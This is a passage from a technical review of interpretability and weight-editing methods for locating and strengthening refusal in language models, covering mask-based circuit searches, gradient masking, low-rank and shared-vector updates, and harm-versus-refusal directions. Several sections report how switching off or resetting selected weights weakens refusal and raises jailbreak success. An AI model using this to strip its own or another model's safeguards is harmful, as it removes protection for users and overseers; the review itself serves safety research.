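Every edit to the column affects both prompts equally, because the neuron fires equally on both. The new gate row stops the neuron from firing on the process. SiLU doesn't act on the up part, so a new up row can also make the activation strongly negative, and the neuron then pushes against refusal. Both input edits work only because the residual stream already distinguishes a person from a process.

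Input edits are harder to control, though. A researcher can calculate a column edit's effect on its own layer from activations recorded beforehand, but a new gate row changes the neuron's response to every prompt. For a prompt with $h = (1, 3)$, the edited gate row raises the neuron's contribution from 0.37 to 2.99, which could cause a new wrongful refusal.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) favours the output projection partly for this sort of reason. Its method for preserving safety during later fine-tuning restricts how the down projection can change and leaves gate and up mostly free to learn the new task. It targets the down projection because everything a feed-forward block computes must pass through it. But restricting this matrix protects its response only to the activations used to set the restriction. If fine-tuning changes the gate rows, a harmful prompt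 will produce different activations, and the block will write something different through the same columns. This may be why the method also constrains activations.

### A ranking for every budget

A sparsity penalty or a cut-off produces a mask of one size. A researcher who wants a larger mask may have to train again, and the new mask might not contain the old one. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) drop the penalty and learn a ranking of all the units.

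Each unit $i$ has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. At every training step they draw a budget $k$ at random, anywhere from one unit to all but one, and compute

$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i m_i = k,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a sigmoid top-$k$ mask. With four units whose scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2, it gives:

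| Budget | $c_k$ | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.69 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

A larger budget adds the same amount to every score, so every mask value rises and the order stays the same. The best ten units are therefore always among the best hundred, like the nested dolls in the method's name. At each training step, the model runs with the mask in place, and the gradient of the loss adjusts the scores. Units that help at small budgets should end up with the highest scores.

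The mask is smooth, so it doesn't need a straight-through estimator. But training uses partial values and the final evaluation uses a hard cut, the kind of mismatch SafeEvo is designed to avoid. In tests, the ranking still works well after the hard cut. On *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6 and the next-best entry scored 1.95.

The method was less effective at finding very small circuits. A uniformly drawn budget falls below 1% of the units only once in a hundred steps, so the method is rarely trained on budgets that small. On grammar and arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients generally found smaller sets of neurons. Drawing the budget on a logarithmic scale, which produces small budgets more often, let the method match or beat integrated gradients on most of these tasks.

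Arora and colleagues also found that the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as their own method did but ranked feed-forward blocks differently. None of these tasks involved refusal, but the result is a reason to be cautious about choosing feed-forward units from gradient scores that take little compute.

### What changed between the base and instruct models

The same procedure can rank changes to the weights. Given a base model and its instruct version, each weight vector can take a value between the two:

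$$\theta = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + m\,(\theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{instruct}}).$$

At $m = 0$ a vector keeps its instruct value, at $m = 1$ it returns to its base value, and at $m = 0.25$ it moves a quarter of the way back. Arora and colleagues had a judge score the replies of these mixed models, and used reinforcement learning to update the ranking from the scores. A vector ranks highly if refusal depends on how training changed it.

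Their units are vectors as wide as the residual stream. Each neuron supplies its gate row, up row and output *column*, so this search can select what a neuron writes to the residual stream. Vectors from the attention matrices, token embeddings and normalisation steps are also candidates. Llama-3.1-8B has about two million candidates in total.

Vectors holding about 1% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2% in Llama-3.2-1B, accounted for most of the difference in refusal. Returning them to their base values changed the 8B model's MMLU score from 69.1 to 69.5 and its GSM8K score from 81.0 to 79.5, both within the margin of error. Resetting the weights chosen by the learned ranking lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 74.7 to 71.7, whereas resetting the same share chosen by a gradient method lowered it to 47.5.

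This is good evidence that a small part of the change made by training accounts for much of the refusal behaviour, and that this part is fairly separate from other abilities. It doesn't show that this is the only such part. The method also can't find weights that support refusal but hardly changed after pretraining. Such weights probably exist, because base models already refuse some harmful requests.

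Arora and colleagues describe where the selected vectors lie using enrichment, which compares a layer's or matrix type's share of the selection with its share of the model's weights. At 1B parameters, the early layers were slightly underrepresented, but there was little other pattern. At 8B, the second quarter of the layers and the attention value weights were overrepresented, and the selection included almost none of the token embeddings.

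Value matrices hold only about 1.7% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, so even if they were enriched fivefold, they would make up less than a tenth of the selection. This small share makes the result easier to reconcile with the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which Llama 2's chat model stayed nearly as safe when its attention weights were replaced with the base model's. Individual rows of a value matrix also mean little, for the same reason that individual columns of a head's output matrix do.

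The layers differ more sharply from the mask in *C-Δθ*, which is sparse in the second quarter of the same 8B model. C-Δθ compares refusing and complying runs of one model, whereas Matryoshka Attribution measures dependence on weight changes, and a layer can pass on a refusal signal without having changed much in training. The blocks that Siu and colleagues selected do mostly fall in the second quarter, though their search covered only about the first half of each network. Because there is one reported ranking per model size and no clear pattern in the smaller model, the location at 8B is tentative.

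### Budgets in weights, not units

A search over several kinds of unit needs a common way to count them against its budget. Yan and colleagues put all of GPT-2 medium's heads and feed-forward "neurons" into a single pool without one, and the search picked feed-forward units almost exclusively, even at very small budgets. They attribute this to the pool having 24,576 neurons but only 384 heads, and to the neurons having a much stronger combined effect.

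The first explanation alone makes the count uninformative, since a random draw from this pool would be 98.5% neurons. The "neurons" here are residual coordinates, 1,024 per layer, each with one row of the output projection. Heads and neurons each account for half of the pool's weights, because there are 64 neurons for every head, and a head has 262,144 weights across its four matrices, 64 times the 4,096 in a row of the output projection.

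To fix this, they treated all the neurons in a layer as one component. With a budget of ten components, the method then selected eight attention heads and two feed-forward blocks on an arithmetic task in LLaMA-13B. Grouping reversed the bias in the count, which now overstates attention's share, since the eight heads contain about 21 million weights and the two blocks about 425 million.

*MIB* compares circuits by their connections instead. One coordinate of a component's output counts as a fraction of that component's outgoing connections, so a few coordinates cost less than the whole. This is sensible for tracing the flow of information, but a single head and a whole feed-forward block at about the same depth cost nearly the same. For editing, a limit on weights is more relevant, because it measures how much of the model an edit is free to change:

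$$\sum_i n_i m_i \le B,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of weights in unit $i$ and $B$ is the budget.

SafeEvo's penalty on each row is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the row, though it isn't presented that way. It divides by the number of rows in each matrix, so in Llama-3-8B a down row is penalised 3.5 times as much as a gate row and contains 3.5 times as many weights. The final cut-off partly undoes this by counting every row equally. Matryoshka Attribution avoids the problem because all its vectors have the same length.

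Training can change two equally large sets of weights by different amounts. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of how medical training changed a model's weights, found that among the feed-forward matrices, the down projections had changed most relative to their size. It therefore compares each group of matrices with random selections that contain a similar amount of the update. A ranking of weight changes for refusal would benefit from the same control, since vectors that changed more can have a larger effect.

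The results of the unit-type tests in *SafeSeek* look different when counted in weights rather than units. Yu and colleagues penalised each selected head and each selected feed-forward row equally, then ran the search on Llama-3.1-8B with heads only, with rows only, and with both. The heads-only search selected 8.89% of the heads, or about 95 million weights even without the key and value matrices that heads share. The rows-only search selected 0.32% of the rows, or between 14 and 48 million weights, depending on which matrices the rows belong to.

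Switching off the smaller, feed-forward set weakened refusal much more, with attack success reaching 96% compared with 60% for the heads. It also reduced general knowledge less, lowering the MMLU score by 5.5 points compared with 10.4. Letting the mask choose both kinds of unit gave almost the same attack success as feed-forward rows alone on familiar prompts and lower success on a new dataset. Feed-forward rows therefore seem to contribute more to this model's refusal per weight than whole heads do. That may partly be because a head is a coarse unit, and a search over pieces of heads might reduce the difference.

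## How selected columns are isolated during training

A list of neurons becomes an edited model only after someone trains the weights on the list and holds all the others still. For columns this is slightly awkward. Training libraries can freeze a whole matrix, but a selected column sits in the same matrix as its unselected neighbours, so the matrix has to stay trainable. The usual answer is gradient masking, which multiplies the gradient by a mask so that only the selected weights get an update. (*Mask2Shield* (2026) uses a mask differently, switching off activations during training while every weight stays trainable.)

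### From a list to an update

The list is an index set $S$ of pairs $(\ell, i)$, each naming neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$. For each layer, the researcher builds a mask $\Pi_\ell$ with the same shape as the output projection, putting ones in the columns on the list and zeros everywhere else. The backward pass then computes the gradient $G_\ell$ for the whole matrix. Before the optimiser sees this gradient, a hook (a small function that the library runs during the backward pass) replaces it with $\Pi_\ell \odot G_\ell$. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$, the update is

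$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell - \eta\,(\Pi_\ell \odot G_\ell).$$

In pseudocode:

```
freeze every parameter except the output projections
for each layer l:
    mask[l] = zeros, same shape as W_down[l]
for each (l, i) in S:
    mask[l][:, i] = 1
for each batch:
    loss = cross-entropy on the target tokens
    G = gradient of the loss for each W_down
    for each layer l:
        G[l] = mask[l] * G[l]
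    optimiser step using G
```

The four-neuron block from the first section has a 3 by 4 output projection, and its activations on the example input are $z = (1, 2, 0, 3)$. Suppose the input is a harmful prompt, the training target is a refusal, and the loss would fall fastest if the block's output moved towards $(-1, 1, 0)$. The gradient with respect to the output is then $\delta = (1, -1, 0)$. For a single token, the gradient of the matrix is $\delta z^\top$, so column $i$ of the gradient is $z_i\delta$:

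$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&2&-1\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&3\\-1&-2&0&-3\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the list contains neurons 2 and 4, each row of $\Pi$ is $(0, 1, 0, 1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives

$$\Pi \odot G = \begin{pmatrix}0&2&0&3\\0&-2&0&-3\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-0.2&2&-1.3\\0&1.2&0&0.3\\0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

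The block's output on this prompt moves from $(-2, 2, 5)$ to $(-3.3, 3.3, 5)$. Without the mask, column 1 would also have changed slightly. Column 3 would not have changed even if it had been selected, because neuron 3 has zero activation on this prompt.

Most researchers use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so on the first step every selected weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate. In the example, columns 2 and 4 would both change by $(-0.1, 0.1, 0)$, although neuron 4 fires more strongly than neuron 2. Adam can therefore substantially change the column of a neuron that barely fires on harmful prompts. If that neuron fires strongly on some harmless prompts, the edit will affect those prompts more than the harmful ones.

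Masking the gradient saves no compute or memory, because the backward pass still computes the full gradient and Adam still stores two running averages for every weight in the matrix, including those that are never updated.

### Two trainings and one difference

Kasliwal and colleagues use this procedure twice for each edit in C-Δθ. They make two copies of the original model and train both on the same 700 harmful prompts from one category, with the same mask. The first copy, $\theta^+$, learns to follow each prompt with the opening of a refusal, such as "I must politely decline". The second, $\theta^-$, learns compliant openings such as "Sure! Allow me to". The loss counts only these opening words, so neither copy trains on a full reply. They then add the difference between the copies to the original weights $\theta_0$:

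$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Outside the mask both copies should still equal $\theta_0$, so the difference there is zero.

Subtracting one copy from the other removes any change the two trainings share. Column 2 of the toy matrix starts as $(0, 1, 1)$. Suppose the refusal training changes it by $(-0.2, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the compliance training changes it by $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$. Both raise the third coordinate by the same amount, perhaps because both teach the model to start with a stock phrase, so the difference is $(-0.3, 0.3, 0)$. With $\alpha = 2$, the edited column is $(-0.6, 1.6, 1)$. On a harmful prompt where neuron 2 fires at 2, the edit moves the block's output by $(-1.2, 1.2, 0)$. On a harmless prompt where it fires at 0.1, the edit moves the output by $(-0.06, 0.06, 0)$.

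Kasliwal and colleagues use large strengths, from 1.5 to 3.6. If the two trainings moved the weights by equal and opposite amounts, $\alpha = 0.5$ would reproduce the refusal-trained copy exactly, and the listed strengths would move the model three to seven times as far as the refusal training did. Neither training run moved the weights that far from the original, so only testing can show how such a model behaves.

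Testing is also the only part of the editing stage that uses harmless prompts. The two trainings use only harmful prompts, so nothing in their loss discourages over-refusal. To limit it, Kasliwal and colleagues try strengths from 0.1 to 3 for each model and category. They choose the strength that gives the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping the refusal rate on harmless ones below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal advice, where the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests is blurrier. For example, if $\alpha = 2$ led to refusals of 78% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones, and $\alpha = 3$ led to 85% and 13%, they would choose 2 for an edit about crime and 3 for an edit about legal advice. Each trial takes little compute, since the difference has already been calculated and only its multiplier changes.

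The published settings do not quite match this description. One edit uses a strength of 3.6, outside the stated range. For Gemma-3-4B, one appendix table gives a strength of 2.5 for every category and another gives 1.3 to 1.6 for what appear to be the same edits. On the reported test, four of the 30 edits also exceed their cap, the worst with a refusal rate of 15.8% on harmless prompts. That could happen if Kasliwal and colleagues checked the cap on different prompts, but they describe only a training set and a test set. Anyone repeating the work would have to choose the strengths themselves.

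### A fifth of the columns, under a twentieth of the model

Kasliwal and colleagues describe their masks both as the top 15% or 20% of components and as less than 5% of the model's parameters. Both can be true, because the percentages have different denominators. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream is 4,096 wide and each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, so the output projections hold

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 14{,}336 \approx 1.88 \text{ billion weights}.$$

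That is about 23% of a model with 8.03 billion. A fifth of the columns holds about 376 million weights, or 4.7% of the model. Four of the five edits to this model used 15%, which comes to 3.5%. (One sentence in the paper says that the mask covers roughly 5% of the *eligible* parameters, which mixes up the two denominators.)

This arithmetic does not settle the earlier question of whether the mask selects columns or rows, because a fifth of the rows of a matrix contains exactly as many weights as a fifth of its columns. The appendix reports 25,395 selected channels out of 126,976, which is 31 layers of 4,096 with the first layer left out. The possible readings give these totals:

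| What the mask selects | Units | Weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the columns in 32 layers | 91,750 | 376 million | 4.7% |
| 20% of the columns in 31 layers | 88,883 | 364 million | 4.5% |
| 25,395 rows | 25,395 | 364 million | 4.5% |
| 25,395 columns | 25,395 | 104 million | 1.3% |

The last row is the mismatch raised earlier, in which the code scores residual coordinates but uses their numbers to pick columns. Such code would run without an error, since every coordinate number from 0 to 4,095 is also a valid column number, but it could edit only the first 4,096 of the 14,336 columns in each layer. Checking the masks for indices above 4,095, which can only refer to neurons, would quickly show whether the code has this mismatch, but Kasliwal and colleagues plan to share the masks only with people they have vetted.

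### Masking a low-rank update

Yu and colleagues put the mask into the formula for the weights instead of applying it to the gradient. In what they call Safety Circuit Alignment, the original matrix stays frozen and training adjusts only a LoRA add-on:

$$W' = W + M B A.$$

Here $B$ has as many rows as $W$ and only 16 columns, $A$ has 16 rows and as many columns as $W$, and $M$ is the diagonal mask from the circuit search. Multiplying $BA$ on the left by $M$ keeps the selected rows and sets the others to zero, so $W'$ differs from $W$ only in the selected rows.

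To restrict an update to columns, the mask has to go on the right:

$$W' = W + B A N.$$

In the toy example, a rank-1 update with $B = (1, -1, 0)^\top$ and $A = (1, 2, 0, 3)$ gives the matrix $G$ above. A left mask that selects the first row keeps $(1, 2, 0, 3)$ and zeros the rows below, so the update changes only what the neurons add to the first residual coordinate. A right mask with diagonal $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ keeps columns 2 and 4, so the update changes only what neurons 2 and 4 write. For an output projection, the left mask $M$ has one diagonal entry per residual coordinate, and the right mask $N$ has one per neuron.

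The left mask suits the units Yu and colleagues edit, which are rows, including the gate and up rows that determine when a neuron fires. To edit a whole neuron, one would use left masks on the gate and up projections and a right mask on the output projection, all built from the same list. Their version of SN-Tune does something close to this by pairing rows of the up projection with columns of the output projection.

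The low rank also restricts how the selected rows can change. Within one matrix, the change to every selected row is a linear combination of the same 16 rows of $A$. Llama-3-8B has an average of 108 selected rows per matrix (10,376 rows across 96 matrices), so these rows can't all change independently, as they can with gradient masking.

Masking also makes the size of the edit harder to state. Yu and colleagues report 28.3 million trainable weights for this model, or 0.35% of the total, regardless of what the mask selects. About 16.8 million of these are in the $B$ matrices, but only the roughly 166,000 in the selected rows can affect the model, because the mask cancels the rest. The edit changes between 43 and 149 million of the model's weights, far more than it trains. The number depends on how many of the selected rows are in the output projections, which have longer rows.

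### One shared update per cluster

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) train far fewer parameters by making each group of neurons share one update. They record the outputs of the gate and up projections on harmful and harmless prompts, keeping each unit's highest value on each prompt, and train a linear probe for each layer to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They select units with unusually large positive probe weights, by default more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. They then group the selected units in each projection by the similarity of their responses across the prompts.

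Each group $c$ gets one trainable vector $u_c$, and everything else stays frozen. For a selected gate row, the edited weights are

$$g_i' = g_i + u_{c(i)},$$

where $c(i)$ is the group that neuron $i$ belongs to. The same rule applies to rows of the up projection. (Behrouzi and colleagues call these columns, because they multiply vectors from the other side.) NeST therefore edits when neurons fire and leaves their output columns alone. After training, they add the vectors to the weights, so the finished model has the same architecture and running cost as before.

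The gradient for a shared vector is the sum of the gradients for the rows in its group. If two rows would benefit from opposite changes, their gradients cancel and neither change is made. Behrouzi and colleagues found that gradients in Llama-3.2-1B were more alike within groups than between them, which supports the grouping, at least in that model.

The training set contained 20,000 examples, half of them plainly worded harmful requests with refusals and half ordinary reasoning questions with helpful answers. The main test used 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests through role play and similar tricks. The table gives averages over ten text-only models, and its last column comes from a second set of jailbreaks.

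| Method | Trained weights | Attack success, Qwen3Guard judge | Attack success, Llama Guard 3 judge | Attack success, JailBreakV-28k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 44.5% | 17.0% | 38.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% | 1.5% |

The drop from 44.5% to 1.1% is impressive for so few trained weights, and the training set contained no jailbreaks. NeST's advantage over LoRA depends heavily on the judge, though. With Llama Guard 3, their averages differ by half a point, and LoRA does better on four of the ten models.

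Sharing updates reduces the number of trained weights but doesn't improve safety. When Behrouzi and colleagues gave every selected unit its own vector, they trained 5.3 million weights and attack success fell further, to 0.3%. The standard method edits the same rows, so it must also change about 5.3 million weights, though it trains only 0.4 million numbers. Using a single group per layer gave 1.5% attack success, so the grouping itself seems to contribute fairly little.

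The choice of neurons might also contribute little. The selection is fairly stable, with an average Jaccard overlap of 77% between probe runs and 90% between two sources of harmful prompts. But stability doesn't show that these neurons are better targets than others, and the reported ablations don't include training the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Raising the selection cut-off from two to four standard deviations increased attack success from 0.5% to 3.7%, but this could be because important neurons were left out or just because the edit was smaller.

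Over-refusal averaged 0.9%, but the 500 harmless prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless half of the training data. They lack the alarming-sounding wording of XSTest requests, which is where wrongful refusal usually happens, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle such requests. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and by less than a point on GSM8K.

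The selection can be reused on fine-tuned models. Other developers had fine-tuned the same ten models for purposes such as medical advice and mathematics, and the average attack success rate on these versions was 53.8%. Behrouzi and colleagues kept the neurons and groups from the original models and trained new shared vectors on the fine-tuned versions, which lowered the rate to 0.8%. They don't report whether those versions kept their specialised skills.

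### How unselected weights can still move

A weight with a zero gradient can still change, because optimisers may also apply other updates, such as weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step to discourage large values. According to its documentation, the *AdamW* optimiser in PyTorch, a widely used training library, multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step regardless of its gradient, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is 0.01 by default. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which Kasliwal and colleagues use for several models, 700 steps would shrink the unselected weights by only 0.007%. At the library's default rate of 0.001, they would shrink by 0.7%.

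Ordinary Adam with weight decay is much worse for masked weights. *CAST* (2025), a paper on training sparse models, explains that Adam adds the decay term to the gradient and then rescales the result by the gradient's recent size, so weights with larger gradients decay less. A masked weight has no other gradient, so Adam rescales the decay term alone, which produces a step of nearly the full learning rate towards zero. Over 700 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.02 could lose about a third of its size. The mask doesn't prevent this, because the optimiser adds the decay after the hook has zeroed the gradient.

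Kasliwal and colleagues use Adam and don't list a setting for weight decay. If they did use weight decay, it would shift the unselected weights of both copies by the same amount, because the copies start from the same weights and take the same number of steps. The shifts would cancel in $\theta^+ - \theta^-$, leaving the unselected weights in the final model unaffected. However, the selected columns would still have trained alongside slightly altered weights.

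Momentum causes a similar problem when masking starts partway through training. Adam moves each weight according to a running average of past gradients, and with the usual settings that average keeps 90% of its value at each step. If a weight has been moving steadily when the mask zeroes its gradient, it will keep moving, by a total of about nine more full steps. Applying the mask from the first step, with a new optimiser, avoids this because the average starts at zero and stays there.

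PyTorch's forum has several threads about both problems. Suggestions in *How to partially freeze weights of one layer?* include creating a new optimiser or resetting its running averages. A more robust fix, from *Applying optimizer to a slice of a variable*, is to copy the original values back into the frozen part after every step. PyTorch skips a parameter that has no gradient, as opposed to a gradient of zero, but this works only for whole matrices, not selected columns.

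Training can also change the model's behaviour through parameters that the mask doesn't cover. Each normalisation step has a trainable scale for every residual coordinate. Llama-3.1-8B has only about 266,000 of these scales, or 0.003% of its weights, but raising one from 1 to 1.1 in front of a feed-forward block changes the input to all 14,336 neurons in that block. Some models, including the Gemma family, also have tied weights, which means they use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens. If that matrix stays trainable, a change that makes "Sorry" more likely as an output also changes the vector that represents "Sorry" in a prompt. The safest approach is to explicitly freeze everything outside the masked matrices.

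The methods of Yu and colleagues and of Behrouzi and colleagues are less vulnerable to weight decay and momentum because they freeze the original weights and train only parameters that affect the selected rows. Decay might shrink $A$, $B$ or $u_c$, but it can't change an unselected row.

### Checking the mask

The test for a leak is to save a copy of the model before training and compare it with the result:

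```
for each parameter P in the model:
    change = P_after - P_before
    if P is a masked output projection:
        every unselected column of change must be exactly 0
        selected columns should contain nonzero entries
    else:
        every entry of change must be exactly 0
```

The comparison should require exact equality, since a tolerance could hide a small drift spread over billions of weights. Both copies need to be in the same number format, because converting from 32 to 16 bits rounds nearly every weight. For C-Δθ, the check should cover $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ as well as the final model, because drift that is identical in both would cancel in the final model. Yu and colleagues confirmed that the gradients of unselected weights were exactly zero in their version of SN-Tune. This is a useful test of the mask, but it would miss any changes the optimiser makes to those weights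 afterwards.

Passing this check shows that the edit stayed within the selected columns, but the rest of the model can still behave differently. In the toy example, the edit moved the block's output from $(-2, 2, 5)$ to $(-3.3, 3.3, 5)$. The block's output is added to the incoming vector $(1, 2, -1)$, so the residual stream changes from $(-1, 4, 4)$ to $(-2.3, 5.3, 4)$. Suppose the next layer has a neuron with gate row $(0, 1, -1)$. Ignoring normalisation, its gate input was $4 - 4 = 0$, so the neuron was inactive. The gate input is now $5.3 - 4 = 1.3$, so the neuron can fire, although none of its weights have changed.

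Attention heads in later layers also read the altered stream and may therefore attend to different tokens. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can make a model refuse borderline requests and can change abilities that their benchmarks don't measure. The mask makes an edit easier to audit, but finding the edit's side effects still requires testing the whole model.

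## Where harm is recognised and where refusal is written

A request for help building a bomb can change a model's internal state at the word "bomb", several tokens and many layers before the model writes "Sorry". "The location of refusal" could therefore mean the place where the model recognises harm or the place where it produces the refusal. Methods for finding refusal differ in which of these they measure, which explains some of the disagreement between their results.

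### Two directions at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply.

At the instruction's last token, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last template token, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The residual stream therefore seems to encode harmfulness at the earlier position and whether the model will refuse at the later one. Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

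Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so another test was needed to tell the two apart. The model was asked whether a request, such as one to make a cake, could cause harm, and was told to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

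The result for the refusal direction is less informative than it looks, because the answer was already "No" and a vector that simply favours negative words would keep it that way, whatever its effect on the model's assessment of harm. A reader of the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* also pointed out that "No" answers the question rather than declining it. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal tokens.

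How far the two directions differ also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. Studies of different layers could therefore disagree about whether there is a single shared direction or two.

A further problem with the earlier position is that instructions end in different words. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained the projections onto a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. That study used different models from those Zhao and colleagues used, but it shows how a direction estimated at the earlier position can reflect the final word as well as harmfulness.

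### Scoring what each block adds

Comparing token positions doesn't identify the components responsible. Weng and colleagues therefore scored every attention and feed-forward update in 18 pairs of base and instruct models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They mainly used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless prompts with closely matched wording.

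To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe on each update. They report its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). To measure writing, they applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream partway through the network, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a score $z_v(h)$ for each token $v$. Their Refusal Evidence Score compares a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance tokens, such as "Sure" and "Here":

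$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}, \qquad z(h) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h).$$

The Refusal Writing Score of a block is the change in this quantity when the model adds the block's update:

$$\text{RWS}^A_\ell = \text{RES}(x^{\text{attn}}_\ell) - \text{RES}(x_\ell), \qquad \text{RWS}^M_\ell = \text{RES}(x_{\ell+1}) - \text{RES}(x^{\text{attn}}_\ell).$$

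A block that pushes every prompt towards refusal would score highly on this measure. $\Delta\text{RWS}$ therefore measures selective writing by subtracting the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

Suppose a model has one layer, no normalisation, and a two-dimensional residual stream that starts at $(0, 0)$. The only refusal token is "Sorry", whose score equals the second coordinate. The only compliance token is "Sure", which always scores zero. RES therefore equals the second coordinate.

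| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Selective writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention adds | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | |
| RES after attention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward block adds | (0, 2) | (0, 0.5) | |
| RES after feed-forward block | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A probe on the attention update would separate these prompts perfectly, but attention gets a writing score of zero because the first coordinate affects neither token. The score attributes all the writing to the feed-forward block, even though that block can treat the prompts differently only because attention has already separated them.

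### What post-training strengthened

Real models resemble this example. In all 36 models, probes on attention updates had a higher average AUC across layers than probes on feed-forward updates, with the largest gap in the early layers. Adding the early attention updates also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the stream, but adding feed-forward updates did not. However, the probes were trained and tested on the same benchmark, and *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that probes can score well on such tests by detecting superficial wording. Matching the prompts reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

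In all 18 instruct models, feed-forward layers contributed more in total to selective refusal writing than attention layers did. Post-training strengthened feed-forward writing in all 18 model pairs and attention writing in 12, but the probes showed no consistent improvement. Post-training therefore seems to teach models mainly to act on a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that they can already make.

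Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement with 16 control vocabularies to check that the blocks weren't just writing more strongly in general. Positive feed-forward writing towards refusal was 1.10 times the control level in base models and 4.20 times in instruct models. For attention, the ratio was 0.77 in base models and 1.63 in instruct models.

The writing also shifted to later layers in instruct models. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 63.86% of positive feed-forward writing in these models, compared with 23.01% in base models, which is about what an even spread would give. But the models differed in input as well as training, because the instruct models received a chat template and the base models received a plain prompt.

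When both models in six of the pairs received identical text, feed-forward writing was still stronger in every instruct model, but the last quarter's share rose in only two pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly, from 25.41% to 22.60%. Stronger writing is therefore a well-supported effect of post-training, while the shift to late layers depends on the context. (The identical text had no chat template, which is unusual for an instruct model, so this control has its own bias.)

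### Restoring the feed-forward updates

The probes and writing scores don't show that one stage feeds the other. To test whether it does, Weng and colleagues ran a harmless prompt and replaced the attention updates in a few recognition layers with those from its harmful counterpart. They then repeated this while holding the feed-forward updates in a few later layers at their original values. If the replacement raises RES by 5 on its own but by only 2 with the feed-forward updates held fixed, then holding those updates fixed has blocked 60% of the effect.

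Without reasoning, restoration blocked 64% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B, but only 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. In Gemma, the attention replacement also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 14 to 58 out of 100, and restoration brought them back to 16. Replies changed much less in Qwen3.5 and in the configurations with reasoning.

A further control used 50 new pairs of prompts to compare restoring feed-forward updates with restoring attention updates at the same later layers. Restoring feed-forward updates removed 26.5% of the effect in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3 and 82.8% in Gemma. Restoring attention updates removed 19.2% in Gemma and made the effect larger in Llama and Qwen3. This is good evidence that the harm signal acts partly through later feed-forward blocks, and mostly through them in Qwen3 and Gemma.

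The main test restored blocks in layers 14–18 of 32 in Llama, 21–23 of 36 in Qwen3 and 32–35 of 48 in Gemma, counting from zero. All of these lie before the last quarter of the layers, so they are not the very late blocks with the largest writing scores.

In Qwen3, the random control happened to select layers 32, 33 and 35, three of the last four. Restoring them blocked 30% of the effect, less than half as much as restoring layers 21–23. At least in this model, the last layers seem to depend heavily on the middle layers' output, though one random draw can't establish this more generally.

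### When the answer begins

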